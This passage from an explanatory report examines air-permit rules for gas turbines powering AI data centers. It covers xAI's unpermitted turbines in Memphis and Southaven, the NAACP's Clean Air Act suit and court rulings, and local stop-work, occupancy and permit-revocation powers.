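Without catalysts, the site would emit more than twice the 250-ton threshold and count as a major source. Catalysts would bring it well below the threshold, and it would avoid major-source review as long as no other pollutant exceeds the limit. The company could instead leave out the catalysts and run all 15 turbines for no more than 46% of the year, which would keep emissions just under 250 tons, but that is little use to a data center that needs the turbines around the clock.

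A site that stays below the threshold only because of such limits is called a *synthetic minor* source. The limits must be enforceable, and they can be set just below the threshold. *Trump moves to ease environmental rules for data centers* (Harder, 2026) describes a Texas permit that allows the power developer VoltaGrid to emit 49.97 tons of nitrogen oxides a year in an area where the threshold is 50. The margin is 60 pounds, which one of the example's turbines would emit in just over seven hours without a catalyst.

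Environmental groups have threatened to sue over VoltaGrid's permit and another Texas data center project. They allege that companies are dividing or limiting projects to qualify as minor sources. Agencies generally must count equipment together if it is on adjacent land, under common control and part of the same kind of business. A developer who puts the turbines in a separate company may therefore have to show that the data center doesn't control that company.

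The calculation is different for backup generators because they rarely run. EPA guidance from 1995 assumes 500 hours a year for an emergency generator, unless the permit sets another limit. The generators in Sierra Club's count average about 2.6 megawatts. Federal standards allow large emergency diesels to emit up to 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburned hydrocarbons combined per kilowatt-hour. If all of that were nitrogen oxides, each generator could emit about 9 tons a year, and 28 of them would exceed 250 tons. A permit that capped each one at 100 hours a year would reduce the total to about 51 tons.

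### The minor-source route

S&P Global reports that data centers and their power suppliers often rely on minor-source permits. Federal law requires states to review minor sources but lets the states decide most of the details. A state may skip case-by-case technology review and detailed modelling or, like Texas, offer a permit by rule.

Sources permitted as minor can still add up to a lot of pollution. Amazon's minor-source permits in Northern Virginia allow its backup generators to emit a total of 4,200 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which Sierra Club compares to a mid-sized coal plant. Actual emissions are probably far lower, since the generators run mainly during tests and outages. But a long regional blackout would start many of them at once, and regulators who review each site separately might not consider the combined effect.

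In July 2026, the EPA proposed letting states decide whether to notify the public and take comments for 30 days before issuing certain minor-source permits. Federal rules now require both. The agency received more than 4,200 comments and had not finalized the rule by October 6, according to *Data Center Permits Draw EPA Rule Pushback* (Jones, 2026). Supporters of the proposal told the EPA that it had never set clear rules for public participation and that practice varies between states. If the EPA finalizes the rule and a state drops the notice, neighbors might not learn about turbines until the state has approved them.

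### The January 2026 turbine standards

In January 2026 the EPA issued new limits on nitrogen oxides from gas turbines whose construction began after December 13, 2024. The agency's *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026) sets the limits by turbine size and use. A permit can be stricter than these standards but not looser.

| New turbine burning natural gas | Limit (parts per million) |
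|---|---|
| Large (over 850 million Btu an hour), running above 45% of capacity | 5 |
| Large, running at or below 45% | 9 or 25, depending on efficiency |
| Medium (over 50 and up to 850 million Btu an hour), running above 45% | 15 |
| Medium, running at or below 45% | 25 |
| Small (up to 50 million Btu an hour) | 25 |
| Temporary (up to 850 million Btu an hour, at most 24 months on site) | 25 |

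Only the 5 ppm limit is based on the use of a catalyst. The EPA's December 2024 proposal would have based the limits for many more turbines on catalysts, including turbines like those in the example if they ran all year. Industry commenters objected to the cost, and the EPA agreed that it was not reasonable for small and medium turbines. Clean Air Task Force's *EPA’s final rule falls short of proposed limits on air pollution* (2026) called the final rule "far weaker" than the proposal.

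For natural gas, 15 ppm is about 0.055 pounds per million Btu, the rate the example uses for turbines without a catalyst. A company could therefore meet the new federal standard with every turbine and still have a major source, because the standard doesn't limit how many turbines a company installs. Major-source review, or the wish to avoid it, gives the company a reason to add catalysts.

The rule also created the temporary category. The owner of a temporary turbine needs only a manufacturer's certificate and a performance test every five years. If the turbine stays longer than 24 months, it retroactively loses its temporary status for the whole period. The owner can't restart the 24-month period by moving the turbine within the site or replacing it with another temporary turbine.

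### Nonroad engines and temporary turbines

A company would avoid the permit entirely if its turbines counted as *nonroad engines*. The Clean Air Act excludes these from its definition of a stationary source and regulates them, like cars and tractors, mainly through standards for manufacturers. EPA rules allow a portable engine, such as a generator on a trailer, to qualify if it stays in one place for less than 12 months. A turbine is a type of internal combustion engine, and some large ones come on trailers. On this reading, a company could run dozens of these turbines for most of a year without an air permit.

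But another part of the same definition excludes any engine subject to the federal standards for new stationary sources. Those standards apply to turbines that burn more than 10 million Btu an hour, even if they are on trailers. The turbines in the example burn 15 times that much. Under the current rules, the nonroad argument therefore looks weak for any turbine large enough to be useful to an AI campus.

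The EPA considered exempting temporary turbines from the new standards, which could have reclassified portable ones as nonroad engines. It decided against this because it has no nonroad standards for turbines, so an exemption could have left them with no emission limits. But under the rule, if the agency later adopts nonroad standards for portable turbines, those that meet them will no longer count as stationary. *xAI Colossus Memphis* describes the January rule as closing the nonroad loophole, but the EPA could reopen it by adopting such standards.

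The EPA's air chief, Aaron Szabo, confirmed in March that the agency was considering treating large on-site generators as mobile sources, according to Collins and Boudreau (2026), in *'Mobile' Sources For On-Site Generation May Be A Risky Bet*. In September, John Walke of the Natural Resources Defense Council said senior EPA officials had told his group that a "hasty rulemaking proposal" was under way, Harder reported. Such a rule would take away much of a state's power to withhold approval from a campus running on portable turbines, because federal law also restricts the emission standards states can set for nonroad engines.

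Some companies and regulators also argue that temporary turbines don't need a permit even if they are stationary. Federal rules forbid a company to "begin actual construction" of a major source without a permit, and define that phrase as on-site work "of a permanent nature". These companies and regulators argue that placing a turbine on a site for a few months is not permanent work.

The NAACP replies that the Clean Air Act has no exemption for temporary major sources. It adds in its brief that turbines on concrete pads, with gas, water and power lines, are permanent anyway. The January rule supports the first point because it covers how states should review temporary turbines that are part of a major source. It lets states leave temporary emissions out of part of the air-quality analysis but still requires a permit. Local regulators in Memphis and state regulators in Mississippi nevertheless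 accepted versions of the arguments for an exemption in xAI's case.

### Building before the permit arrives

In 1978 the EPA decided that a company waiting for a major-source permit could plan, order equipment, clear and grade the land, and store materials on the site. The company could not pour foundations, lay underground pipes or put up permanent storage buildings. The agency worried that officials would find it very hard to refuse a permit if refusal left a finished building idle. In 1996 the agency gave the same reason for keeping the policy, and warned about companies that put "equity in the ground".

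The EPA applied the policy strictly. In a 1978 memo, it said that if a company would not build a waste-treatment plant without its incinerator, no work could start on any part of the plant until the incinerator had its permit. By the same reasoning, a data hall that depended on turbines at the site would have to wait for the turbines' permit. In 1995 the agency told Minnesota that footings for emitting equipment could not go in before the permit was issued, even to avoid the winter freeze.

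The September 2025 guidance that loosened this policy was a letter about a factory that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC was building in Arizona. The letter said the county could let TSMC build the factory's outer shell without a permit, as long as the work included no emitting equipment or foundations for it. The May 2026 proposal would extend this approach nationwide to utility lines, some buildings and some concrete pads. The EPA had planned to finish the rule by September, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Clarifies Its Interpretation of What Constitutes Begin Actual Construction*. *Data Center Permits Face EPA Oversight Shift* (Jones, 2026) reported in mid-October that some of the agency's 2026 permitting changes were still proposals.

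The change could save a developer many months. If a large training cluster takes 15 months to build and the air permit takes a year, doing one after the other takes 27 months. Building the halls during the review could bring that close to 15, if the company has its other approvals and can install the turbines quickly. The company would bear the risk of a refusal, as the EPA stated in its letter about TSMC. But the agency would also find it harder to refuse a permit when a finished data center next door needed the power, which was the EPA's concern in 1978.

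The proposal may face a difficult legal challenge. The EPA argues that a permit covers only the parts of a site that emit pollution, because the Clean Air Act defines a source by its emissions. Since 2024, however, courts have had to interpret unclear laws themselves rather than defer to agencies. The Supreme Court has also said that an interpretation from around the time Congress passed a law can deserve "great weight", and the EPA adopted its stricter policy in 1978, a year after Congress created the program.

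### Delay and protection

The industry's best argument is that the rule delays work that doesn't pollute. In a press release, EPA (2026) said the existing definition slowed parts of projects that had no effect on health or the environment. Jenner & Block adds that states have interpreted the rule inconsistently, so the same early work may be legal in one state and forbidden in another. When turbines are needed for emergency power, the review can outlast the emergency. Michele Nellenbach of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told Harder that faster construction and strong environmental safeguards "are not mutually exclusive".

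Supporters of the review point to the pollution it prevents. In the example, catalysts cut the site's potential emissions by 469 tons a year. The NAACP brief also cites a federal court's finding that there is no safe level of fine particles, so even a site that meets every national standard can do some harm. Michael Gerrard, founder of Columbia University's climate-law center, accused President Trump of attempting a "wholesale bypass of environmental law".

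Industry commenters told the EPA that adding a catalyst to an existing turbine can be much harder than including one from the start, which is another reason to settle the controls before construction. They estimated that at some plants that reuse exhaust heat, the catalyst system would cost $14 million, but making room for it could require replacing a heat-recovery unit for $50 million. A company that installs turbines before the controls are settled may therefore have a stronger claim that the controls cost too much.

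Cost is a weaker objection to catalysts for a new AI campus. Commenters said catalysts generally cost more than $20,000 per ton of pollution removed. At $20,000 per ton, controlling pollution from the 15 turbines in the example would cost about $9 million a year. That may be an overestimate for turbines running all year, because the cost per ton falls as a turbine runs more. Even $9 million a year is small for a company spending billions on a campus.

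The time the review takes is harder to defend, especially when a company proposes common turbines with well-understood controls. The EPA has suggested that states write general permits for temporary turbines. A state could write a similar permit for turbines with catalysts, limiting the number per site and requiring public notice. Developers would get a quicker answer and still have a reason to install catalysts. A large group of turbines near homes would still need its own modelling.

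## xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI has powered two AI data centers with gas turbines that had no air permits. It installed up to 35 in Memphis from June 2024, and the county later gave it a permit for 15. In Southaven, Mississippi, less than ten miles away, it has run a larger group since 2025, and the NAACP is suing to shut them down. By early December 2026 there was no sign that any agency or court had ordered a turbine at either site to stop.

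### Memphis, 2024 to 2025

xAI's first cluster needed more power than the local grid could supply at once, so the company brought in turbines. *Primary documents*, an online timeline of the dispute, dates the first sighting to June 2024. The site is near Boxtown, a historically Black community in south Memphis. The Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits there, accepted that turbines staying for less than a year did not need one.

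In July 2025, about a year after the first turbines appeared, the department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines. The permit covers the Solar SMT-130 and requires catalysts, according to the NAACP. These turbines are about the size of the 15 in the earlier example. If all 35 had been that size and none had catalysts, they could have emitted about 1,260 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, five times the usual threshold for a major source.

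The NAACP and another group, Young, Gifted & Green, appealed the permit to the Shelby County Air Pollution Control Board. In December 2025 the board voted 6–1 to dismiss the appeal as moot, meaning a decision would no longer make a practical difference. The board therefore did not rule on whether xAI had needed a permit during the first year. The NAACP had earlier given notice that it might sue over Memphis, but the suit it filed concerns only Southaven.

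### The Southaven turbines

In July 2025 an xAI subsidiary called MZX Tech bought land in Southaven, about a mile from Colossus 2, xAI's second data center in Memphis. On July 25, xAI's vice president of operations told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality that the company planned to put temporary turbines there. The department replied four days later in a two-paragraph letter that it considered the turbines exempt because each would stay on a flatbed trailer, which made it "mobile", and would be on the site for less than 12 months, which made it "temporary".

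xAI began installing turbines by August 1. The first 18 were powering the data center by November, and nine more had arrived by December. The 27 turbines could generate at least 495 megawatts, well above the roughly 300 megawatts of the first Memphis site.

| Date | Turbines without a permit | Nitrogen oxides they could emit per year |
|---|---|---|
| End of August 2025 | 18 | No figure |
| December 2025 | 27 | 1,733 tons |
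| April 14, 2026 | 33 | 2,508 tons |
| Mid-May 2026 | 57 | No figure |
| Later in 2026 | 57 or 59 | Over 5,000 tons |

The NAACP based its counts up to April on aerial photographs and site progress reports. Gizmodo, citing WIRED, reports 57 turbines in mid-May, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing* traces that number to court filings. Other accounts of the case say 59. The two figures probably come from different dates, since xAI had been adding turbines all spring. The alleged total of more than 5,000 tons, reported in Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, doesn't show which count is right, because it implies that each turbine added after April could emit about 100 tons a year whether there were 24 or 26.

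These counts don't show how many turbines ran at once. When the NAACP counted 33 on the site, it said at least 27 were operating. The emissions figures are for turbines running at full capacity all year, so actual pollution is probably lower. The NAACP calls the site by far the largest industrial source of nitrogen oxides in the Memphis area, but it compares what the 27 turbines could emit with the 743 tons that the next-largest source reported.

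While the temporary turbines ran, xAI applied for a permit for a permanent power plant on the same land. Hundreds of residents came to a three-hour hearing on February 17, 2026, and nobody spoke in favor of the project, according to *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI* by the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC). SELC and Earthjustice, another environmental law group, represent the NAACP. Mississippi's Permit Board approved 41 turbines on March 10, three weeks after the hearing, an interval SELC called "absurdly short". The NAACP and Young, Gifted & Green have also appealed that permit.

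The permanent plant should emit much less nitrogen oxide per megawatt. Its 41 turbines will have a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, and MZX Tech estimated in its own study that they will emit almost 425 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. That is about 0.35 tons per megawatt, compared with 3.5 tons for the 27 temporary turbines. Most of the difference comes from pollution controls. Of the 33 turbines on the site in April, only the 14 smallest had adequate controls, according to the NAACP's engineer.

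Mississippi could not have stopped the data center by refusing the permanent permit, because the temporary turbines would still have been running under the department's letter of July 2025. A permit requirement slows a company only if the regulator agrees that the equipment needs a permit, and the state's regulator had decided within four days that these turbines did not need one.

xAI has agreed with the state to start removing the temporary turbines as early as August 2026 and to finish by July 2027, according to an August report on Webull, an investing platform. If the exemption lets each turbine stay less than 12 months, the first 18 should be gone by about August 2026, the next nine by December, and even those that arrived in mid-May by mid-May 2027. The July deadline suggests either that the state is applying the limit loosely or that more turbines arrived during the summer, which could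 explain the count of 59.

### The arguments over the exemption

The NAACP filed its suit on April 14, 2026, as a *citizen suit*, in which private parties enforce an environmental law against an alleged violator. The Clean Air Act requires 60 days' notice for some of the claims, which the NAACP gave on February 13. Aerial photographs show that xAI added six turbines between March 3 and the day of the filing.

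The suit alleges that xAI broke three sets of rules. Mississippi requires a construction permit for any new stationary source of the main air pollutants, large or small. Federal law requires another permit, with the best available controls, for a major source. Separate federal rules cover hazardous pollutants such as formaldehyde. According to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, the NAACP wants the court to declare that xAI broke the law, order it to stop the unpermitted turbines and install the best controls, and impose penalties for every day of violation.

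xAI's simplest defense is that it asked the regulator and got a written answer. The state still supports that answer. A letter quoted in *Trump admin tries to block Clean Air Act lawsuit* confirms that the department had "determined that such temporary gas turbines are 'mobile sources'" and did not need permits. Mississippi officials also told the court that shutting the turbines down would cause "an immediate and substantial disruption to the State's economy". Lin, in *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit*, reported that Governor Tate Reeves joined the calls for dismissal. xAI plans to invest $20 billion in the state.

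The NAACP replies that a state official's letter can't change a federal requirement. A state's air plan becomes federal law once the EPA approves it. The NAACP also cites an appeals court that let a citizen suit go ahead after a state agency had decided no permit was needed. It further argues that the turbines aren't mobile in any ordinary sense and burn too much fuel to count as nonroad engines. Each SMT-130 weighs over 100 tons and is nearly 100 feet long, another model on the site is about twice as heavy, and all of them stand on concrete pads.

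Even if the turbines are temporary, Mississippi's plan covers temporary facilities. It allows the Permit Board to issue a single permit covering several locations for a source that moves between them, a provision there would be little need for if temporary sources were exempt. The NAACP wrote that an exemption based on a developer's stated intentions would replace the permit program "with a pinky swear". Under the plan, a later permit does not excuse a company for having built without one, so the March permit does not cure the earlier breach, if there was one.

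Some of the residents in the case live less than a mile from the turbines. Stephanie Norvell and her husband have survived cancer and have heart conditions, and she worries about gardening and walking near the site. Tracy Thornton used to relax in his garage with the door open but now keeps it closed. Khadijah Sheard, a nurse, moved away. Their statements do not show that the turbines have made anyone ill, but they help establish standing to sue, because a court can treat breathing polluted air, or changing one's habits out of a reasonable fear of it, as an injury.

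The best local evidence on exposure is MZX Tech's study of its permanent plant, which projected that pollution would exceed "significant impact levels" as far as 20 kilometers away. Regulators use those levels to decide whether a project needs closer study, so exceeding one does not mean the air is unsafe. The modeled plant could emit less than a quarter as much nitrogen oxides as the 27 temporary turbines, which no one was required to model before they started. The American Lung Association gave both counties an F for ozone in 2026. Residents have filed a separate class action over noise and vibration, according to IBTimes UK.

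### The Justice Department's attempt to end the case

On June 15, 2026, the federal government asked to join the suit as a plaintiff and then dismiss it. Harvard EELP's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits* calls this the first time the United States had intervened in a citizen suit against a private defendant to argue that the court must dismiss it. xAI also moved to dismiss the suit that day. Its parent company, SpaceX, had gone public days earlier in the largest initial public offering in history, according to Route Fifty's reprint of Lin's story.

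The U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) makes two main legal arguments. The first rests on the Clean Air Act, which lets the government intervene in a citizen suit "as a matter of right at any time". The department argued that this right must include the right to end the case, because Congress meant citizens only to supplement public enforcement. It added that any penalties would go to the U.S. Treasury, so a private group should not be able to collect them on the government's behalf if the government doesn't want them.

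The department's second argument is based on Article II of the Constitution, which gives executive power to the president. The department said that this power includes enforcing federal law, so a statute that let private groups enforce it over the president's objection would raise serious constitutional doubts. It urged the court to avoid those doubts by adopting the government's reading of the Clean Air Act.

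The NAACP has a good answer to the first argument in the text of the Clean Air Act. The Act lets the EPA or the state block a citizen suit over emission standards by bringing its own case and pursuing it diligently, but neither did so here. The Act also has no provision letting the government dismiss a citizen suit. Congress knew how to write one, since the False Claims Act expressly lets the government dismiss a private suit over the objections of the person who brought it. Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk’s Company, xAI* accused the department of seeking veto power over citizen suits in general.

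The government's practical reason was that the military relies on Grok, xAI's family of AI models. In a sworn declaration, Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and artificial intelligence officer at the Department of War, called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security". He said Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national-security work, and one of three suitable for critical missions on secret and top-secret networks. The military used Grok through a system called Maven during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Stanley said it helped US forces use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

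Stanley's declaration is good evidence that the military uses Grok but weaker evidence that it needs these particular turbines. He said that limits on power or spare computing capacity would severely affect many of the department's tools. In August, xAI went further, saying that Grok would "largely cease to function" if it lost the turbines, according to Webull. That may be true of the public chatbot. But xAI also has the first Memphis cluster, with grid power and 15 permitted turbines. Serving military users probably takes only part of xAI's computing, and the company could presumably give those users priority.

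The department argued that the court did not have to examine any of this, because the government has an absolute right to dismiss the suit and judges have no role in reviewing its reasons. If the court had agreed, the government could have had a citizen suit against any data center dismissed just by asking, whether or not the military used that data center.

### What the courts have decided

On September 18, before the trial judge had ruled, the government appealed to the Fifth Circuit, arguing that the judge's silence amounted to a refusal. xAI also asked the appeals court to pause the case and told it that the military relied on Grok for targeting, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). The Fifth Circuit denied a stay.

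Judge Debra Brown of the federal district court in northern Mississippi ruled on the government's motion on October 19. The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) reports that she let the government join the case but held that the Clean Air Act gave it no power to end the suit on its own. She also called the government's appeal premature and gave it until October 23 to file a pleading if it wanted to take part. The government may appeal again now that it has an order to challenge.

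On October 30 Brown denied xAI's motion as well. The company had argued that the NAACP could not sue on behalf of its members, that the states have primary responsibility for air quality, and that the Constitution lets only the executive branch enforce federal law. Other companies had made the same constitutional argument, and in 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear two of those cases. Brown rejected the argument, along with a related claim that Congress had unlawfully given government power to private parties. She also held that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's plan.

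| Question | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| May the NAACP bring this suit? | Yes (Brown, October 30) |
| Does the Constitution forbid citizen suits like this one? | No (Brown, October 30) |
| Can the Justice Department end the suit by itself? | No, but it may take part (Brown, October 19) |
| Are the turbines exempt as mobile sources? | No (Brown, October 30) |
| Did xAI break the Clean Air Act? | Undecided |
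| How much do the turbines pollute, and have they harmed anyone? | Alleged by the NAACP; no finding |
| Does the military depend on these turbines? | Asserted by the government and xAI; no finding |
| Must xAI stop the turbines or pay a penalty? | Undecided |

The decision about mobile sources is the most damaging for xAI. It removes half the reasoning in the state's 2025 letter. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss normally assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so Brown has not found that the turbines emit what the NAACP alleges. But the meaning of "mobile source" in the state's plan is mainly a question of law, so xAI would probably need an appeal, or facts that change the analysis, to reopen it.

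xAI can still argue that the turbines are temporary, or that installing them was not permanent construction under the federal rule for major sources. That second argument is less help against Mississippi's own permit requirement, which covers every new stationary source. The state's letter is also a weak defense against liability, because a company can violate the Clean Air Act without meaning to. It should help xAI more when the court decides on a penalty.

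### The penalty and the cost of idle chips

The NAACP is asking for $124,426 per day of violation, the legal maximum. At that rate, a single violation lasting a year would cost xAI about $45 million. If the violation began on August 1, 2025, when xAI was installing the first turbines, the total would have reached about $61 million by December 5, 2026.

The total could be higher, since the maximum applies to each violation separately. A court might count one violation for each of the three sets of rules, or conceivably one for each turbine. It could also set a lower amount after considering factors such as the seriousness of the violation, the company's size and good faith, and how much the company gained by not complying. xAI's gain was probably large, but it can point to the state's letter as evidence of good faith.

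xAI's alternative was to leave its chips idle until it had a permit or more grid power. If each AI chip needs 2 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, the 495 megawatts from 27 turbines would run about 250,000 chips. Suppose each chip costs $40,000, including its share of the servers and network, and is useful for five years. These per-chip figures are round numbers for illustration, not xAI's own.

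| | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty, one violation | $124,426 | $45 million |
| Maximum penalty, three violations | $373,278 | $136 million |
| Maximum penalty, one violation for each of 27 turbines | $3.4 million | $1.2 billion |
| Cost of owning 250,000 idle chips | $5.5 million | $2 billion |

On these assumptions, each idle chip loses about $22 a day in value, while the maximum penalty for one violation comes to about 50 cents per chip per day, so leaving the chips idle costs 44 times as much. Even if the court counted each turbine as a separate violation, the penalties would total less than the cost of the idle chips. The comparison leaves out whatever xAI would lose by falling behind its competitors.

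The result doesn't depend much on the price of chips. Turbines totaling 495 megawatts produce 11,880 megawatt-hours a day when they run around the clock, so the maximum penalty for one violation adds about one cent per kilowatt-hour, which an AI company short of power would readily pay.

The penalty gives xAI a reason to install pollution controls, but it is far too low to make a company wait for a permit before switching on its turbines. If catalysts cost $20,000 for each ton removed, roughly the industry's estimate, removing 90% of the 1,733 tons that the 27 turbines could emit would cost about $31 million a year, less than the maximum penalty for one violation.

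### The injunction request

An order to switch the turbines off would affect xAI much more than a fine would. On May 6, 2026, the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the unpermitted turbines until xAI had permits and the required controls. The court scheduled a hearing for August 24 and later postponed it. In late November, Earthjustice's page on the case still listed no ruling on the request. Seven months have passed since the NAACP filed it, longer than the 122 days xAI says it took to build its entire first cluster.

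To get an injunction, the NAACP must show that it is likely to win the case, that its members will probably suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favors them, and that the injunction is in the public interest. The October 30 ruling makes it easier to show a likely win, because xAI has lost its main exemption argument. To show irreparable harm, the NAACP cites a case in which a court said that harm is obvious when polluting emissions damage health.

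The military's use of Grok could matter more for the last two conditions than it did in October. Without deciding how important Grok is, Brown could reject the government's claim that it has the power to dismiss the case, but she would have to weigh the effects of turning off the turbines before ordering it. The NAACP takes its four-part test from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), in which the Supreme Court set aside limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training because it thought the need for realistic exercises clearly outweighed the possible harm to whales and other marine mammals.

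The NAACP argues that Congress already weighed the competing interests when it forbade companies to run such a plant without a permit, and that the cost of compliance is an ordinary business expense. Its case also differs from *Winter* because the harm is to people and the defendant is a private company that chose to build before it had a permit. Instead of ordering a full shutdown, the judge could, for example, let xAI keep the 14 smaller turbines with controls or give it a deadline to add catalysts to the others. Either would reduce pollution while leaving some power for military users.

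Further delay in the case helps xAI. If the company keeps to its agreement with the state, the permitted plant will have replaced the last temporary turbines by July 2027. After that, an injunction would have no temporary turbines to shut down, although the NAACP could probably still pursue penalties for the months when they ran.

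## Stopping work and revoking approvals already granted

A city building official can stop a construction crew in an afternoon, while the NAACP is still waiting for a ruling on xAI's turbines in Southaven. But the official's order usually covers only the work that broke a rule and has little effect on a data center that is already running.

### Stop-work orders

Most American building departments enforce a state or local version of the model International Building Code. The code lets the building official issue a *stop-work order* when work violates the code or is unsafe. The order must be in writing, give the reason and state the conditions for resuming work. The official does not have to give advance notice or hold a hearing, and in an emergency can stop work before putting the order in writing. Cities can also use these orders against zoning violations, as the City of Santa Clarita, California,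 does according to its *Stop Work Order Information*.

The builder can appeal a stop-work order to a local board. In New Jersey, the builder has 15 days to appeal, and the board has ten business days to decide. Under the model code, the order stays in force during the appeal, so the crew normally stays idle. In zoning law, an appeal often suspends enforcement. The Standard State Zoning Enabling Act, a federal model from the 1920s, provides for this unless the official certifies that a suspension would put life or property in imminent peril. Virginia and Texas still have versions of that rule, so a developer there who receives a stop-work order over a zoning violation may be able to resume work by appealing.

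Vineland, New Jersey, issued two orders at a 300-megawatt data center that DataOne is building for the cloud company Nebius. The city alleged that crews had started work on fuel cells and a gas storage tank before it approved either, according to WHYY's *City of Vineland, N.J. issues stop-work order to parts of data center*. Ignoring the orders could bring fines of $2,000 per violation per day. If the tank and the fuel cells each count as one violation, the fines would total about $1.5 million a year, on a project that is part of a $17 billion deal with Microsoft. A local opponent said such companies could absorb the fines.

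DataOne said the orders concerned only placing equipment and would not delay the project. The planning board later approved the tank and fuel cells 8–1, according to WHYY's *Vineland planning board approves 2nd phase of 300-megawatt data center plan*, and the company still expected to reach full capacity before the end of the year.

On August 26, East Whiteland Township, Pennsylvania, issued a narrower order, stopping work under a single building permit because the developer had not produced a letter from the water utility confirming an adequate supply. MyChesCo's *East Whiteland Halts Data Center Work Over Water Approval* reports that the order covered footings, concrete pads and a partly built control house. The township's documents did not indicate that work had to stop on the rest of the site.

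The effect of a stop-work order also depends on whether the local government is willing to enforce it. In Weld County, Colorado, the developer Global AI bought a former Carestream Health site that already had an approved site plan. The county had issued permits for building repairs, and its inspectors found four activities that the permits did not cover, according to The Energy Mag's *Global AI Wins Colorado Data Center Permit Amid Power, Water Disputes*. *Weld cites GlobalAI for unpermitted work at data-center site* (Heltzell, 2026) reported the citations on August 3. Three weeks later, Colorado State University's student newspaper, The Collegian, wrote that the county had issued many stop-work orders and that Global AI had continued data-center work without the right permits.

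The company had by then dropped its appeal and promised to correct the violations (Heltzell, 2026, *GlobalAI drops Weld appeal, will work to cure violations*). On September 9 the commissioners approved the data center 5–0 (Wilson, 2026, *Weld County commissioners approve permit for Global AI data center*). The owner of a neighboring industrial park has since sued the commissioners, alleging that they ignored construction violations and improperly helped the developer (Dunn, 2026, *Landowner alleges Weld County commissioners bent rules for data center project*).

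### Occupancy certificates

A builder that ignores a stop-work order still needs a certificate of occupancy from the building official when the work is finished. Under the model code, the official can refuse it if an inspection finds a violation of the building code or of another law the department enforces. The owner gets no separate notice period because the owner is the applicant. The owner can appeal to the same local board, but the building stays out of use while the board decides.

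For an AI company, this is a much bigger threat than $2,000 a day, because a finished hall full of expensive chips would sit idle. But the official must issue the certificate if the building passes, even if the official opposes the project. The official may also issue a temporary certificate for any part that is safe to use, so a campus can open one hall at a time.

Data center opponents in Weld County have proposed a measure that would forbid the county to issue an occupancy permit for any data center without a countywide vote (Woodruff 2026, *Weld County Citizens Collecting Signatures to Block Data Center*). It needed 9,103 signatures to reach the ballot. If such a measure passed during construction, a company could finish its data center but have no right to use it, and would almost certainly sue.

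The model code also lets the official suspend or revoke a certificate already in effect, by written notice, if the department issued it in error or the building violates the code or a local ordinance. In an emergency, the official can have the utility disconnect the building. Either step could shut an operating data center, though a utility may hesitate to cut power. In an earlier North Dakota case, a county commission voted to shut off power to an Atlas Power data center over building-code, zoning and noise problems. Construction Dive reported that the electric cooperative went to court for a ruling. Fines had reached about $224,000.

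### Suspending or revoking a permit

In a *summary suspension*, an agency suspends a permit before holding a hearing. Many states base their rules on the 1961 Model State Administrative Procedure Act. Georgia's version normally requires an agency to tell the permit holder what it did wrong and let it show that it complies before proceedings begin. If the agency finds that public health, safety or welfare "imperatively requires emergency action", it can suspend the permit at once, but it must then promptly start proceedings to decide what happens to the permit. The agency's director or governing board signs the order. The suspension continues during those proceedings unless a court lifts it.

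The power to suspend permits could stop even a running data center from making its own electricity, because running the turbines without an active air permit would be unlawful. It doesn't work against a company that never had a permit. VoltaGrid and Serverfarm applied to build a power plant for a data center in Newton County, Georgia, then apparently started work during the review. The state's Environmental Protection Division sent both companies violation notices around the start of July 2026 ordering them to stop, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta data center didn’t have permits to start construction* (2026). The plan includes 33 gas engines and 37 diesel generators. Mississippi's regulator, by contrast, had told xAI that its turbines needed no permit.

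Ordinary revocation is slower because the hearing comes first. A Virginia zoning board can revoke a special exception it granted if the owner breaks the conditions, but only after public notice and a hearing. The owner then has 30 days to go to court. Texas's environmental commission can revoke a permit after notice and a hearing if the company violated the permit's terms or obtained it by misrepresentation. In both states, the company can generally keep building or operating until the decision. If the approval is revoked, the company needs a court order to continue, because going to court does not normally restore the approval by itself.

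The model building code gives officials a simpler power to suspend or revoke a building permit that the department issued by mistake, based on inaccurate information, or in violation of any local law. The code does not require a hearing first, although the Constitution may.

Even a valid revocation may not stop construction. Google obtained a Belgian permit in 2024 for three air-cooled data centers near Charleroi, then merged two of them into one larger building cooled with river water. The Walloon administration approved the new design in April 2026, and the planning minister revoked that approval in August after residents appealed, according to Stan (2026), in *Greenpeace*. Google appealed the revocation and continued building.

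The work went on for about three months before Greenpeace obtained satellite images and filed an urgent complaint. The minister announced an investigation on November 25, and the next day inspectors told about 300 workers to stop. The building's frame was already complete (AiSeek, *Belgium orders Google to stop work at nearly finished Wallonia data centre*, 2026). Google suspended the work but insisted that it was properly authorized (The Brussels Times, *Google insists Belgian data centre works had been approved*, 2026). The company says the original permit for the air-cooled design is still valid (Sunil, *Google data center projects face shutdowns in Virginia and Belgium*, 2026). A court will hear the case on January 7.

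### When a court voids the approval

A judge can void an approval if the public body that granted it skipped a step the law requires. Someone with standing has to sue in time, and the developer and the government can both argue their side, so a court is usually the slowest way to withdraw an approval. However, a judge can issue a temporary order before ruling. The developer may or may not be allowed to build during an appeal. In the Digital Gateway case, the appeals court barred construction in November 2025, although work had previously been allowed to proceed, according to Construction Owners' *Court halts Digital Gateway construction in Virginia*.

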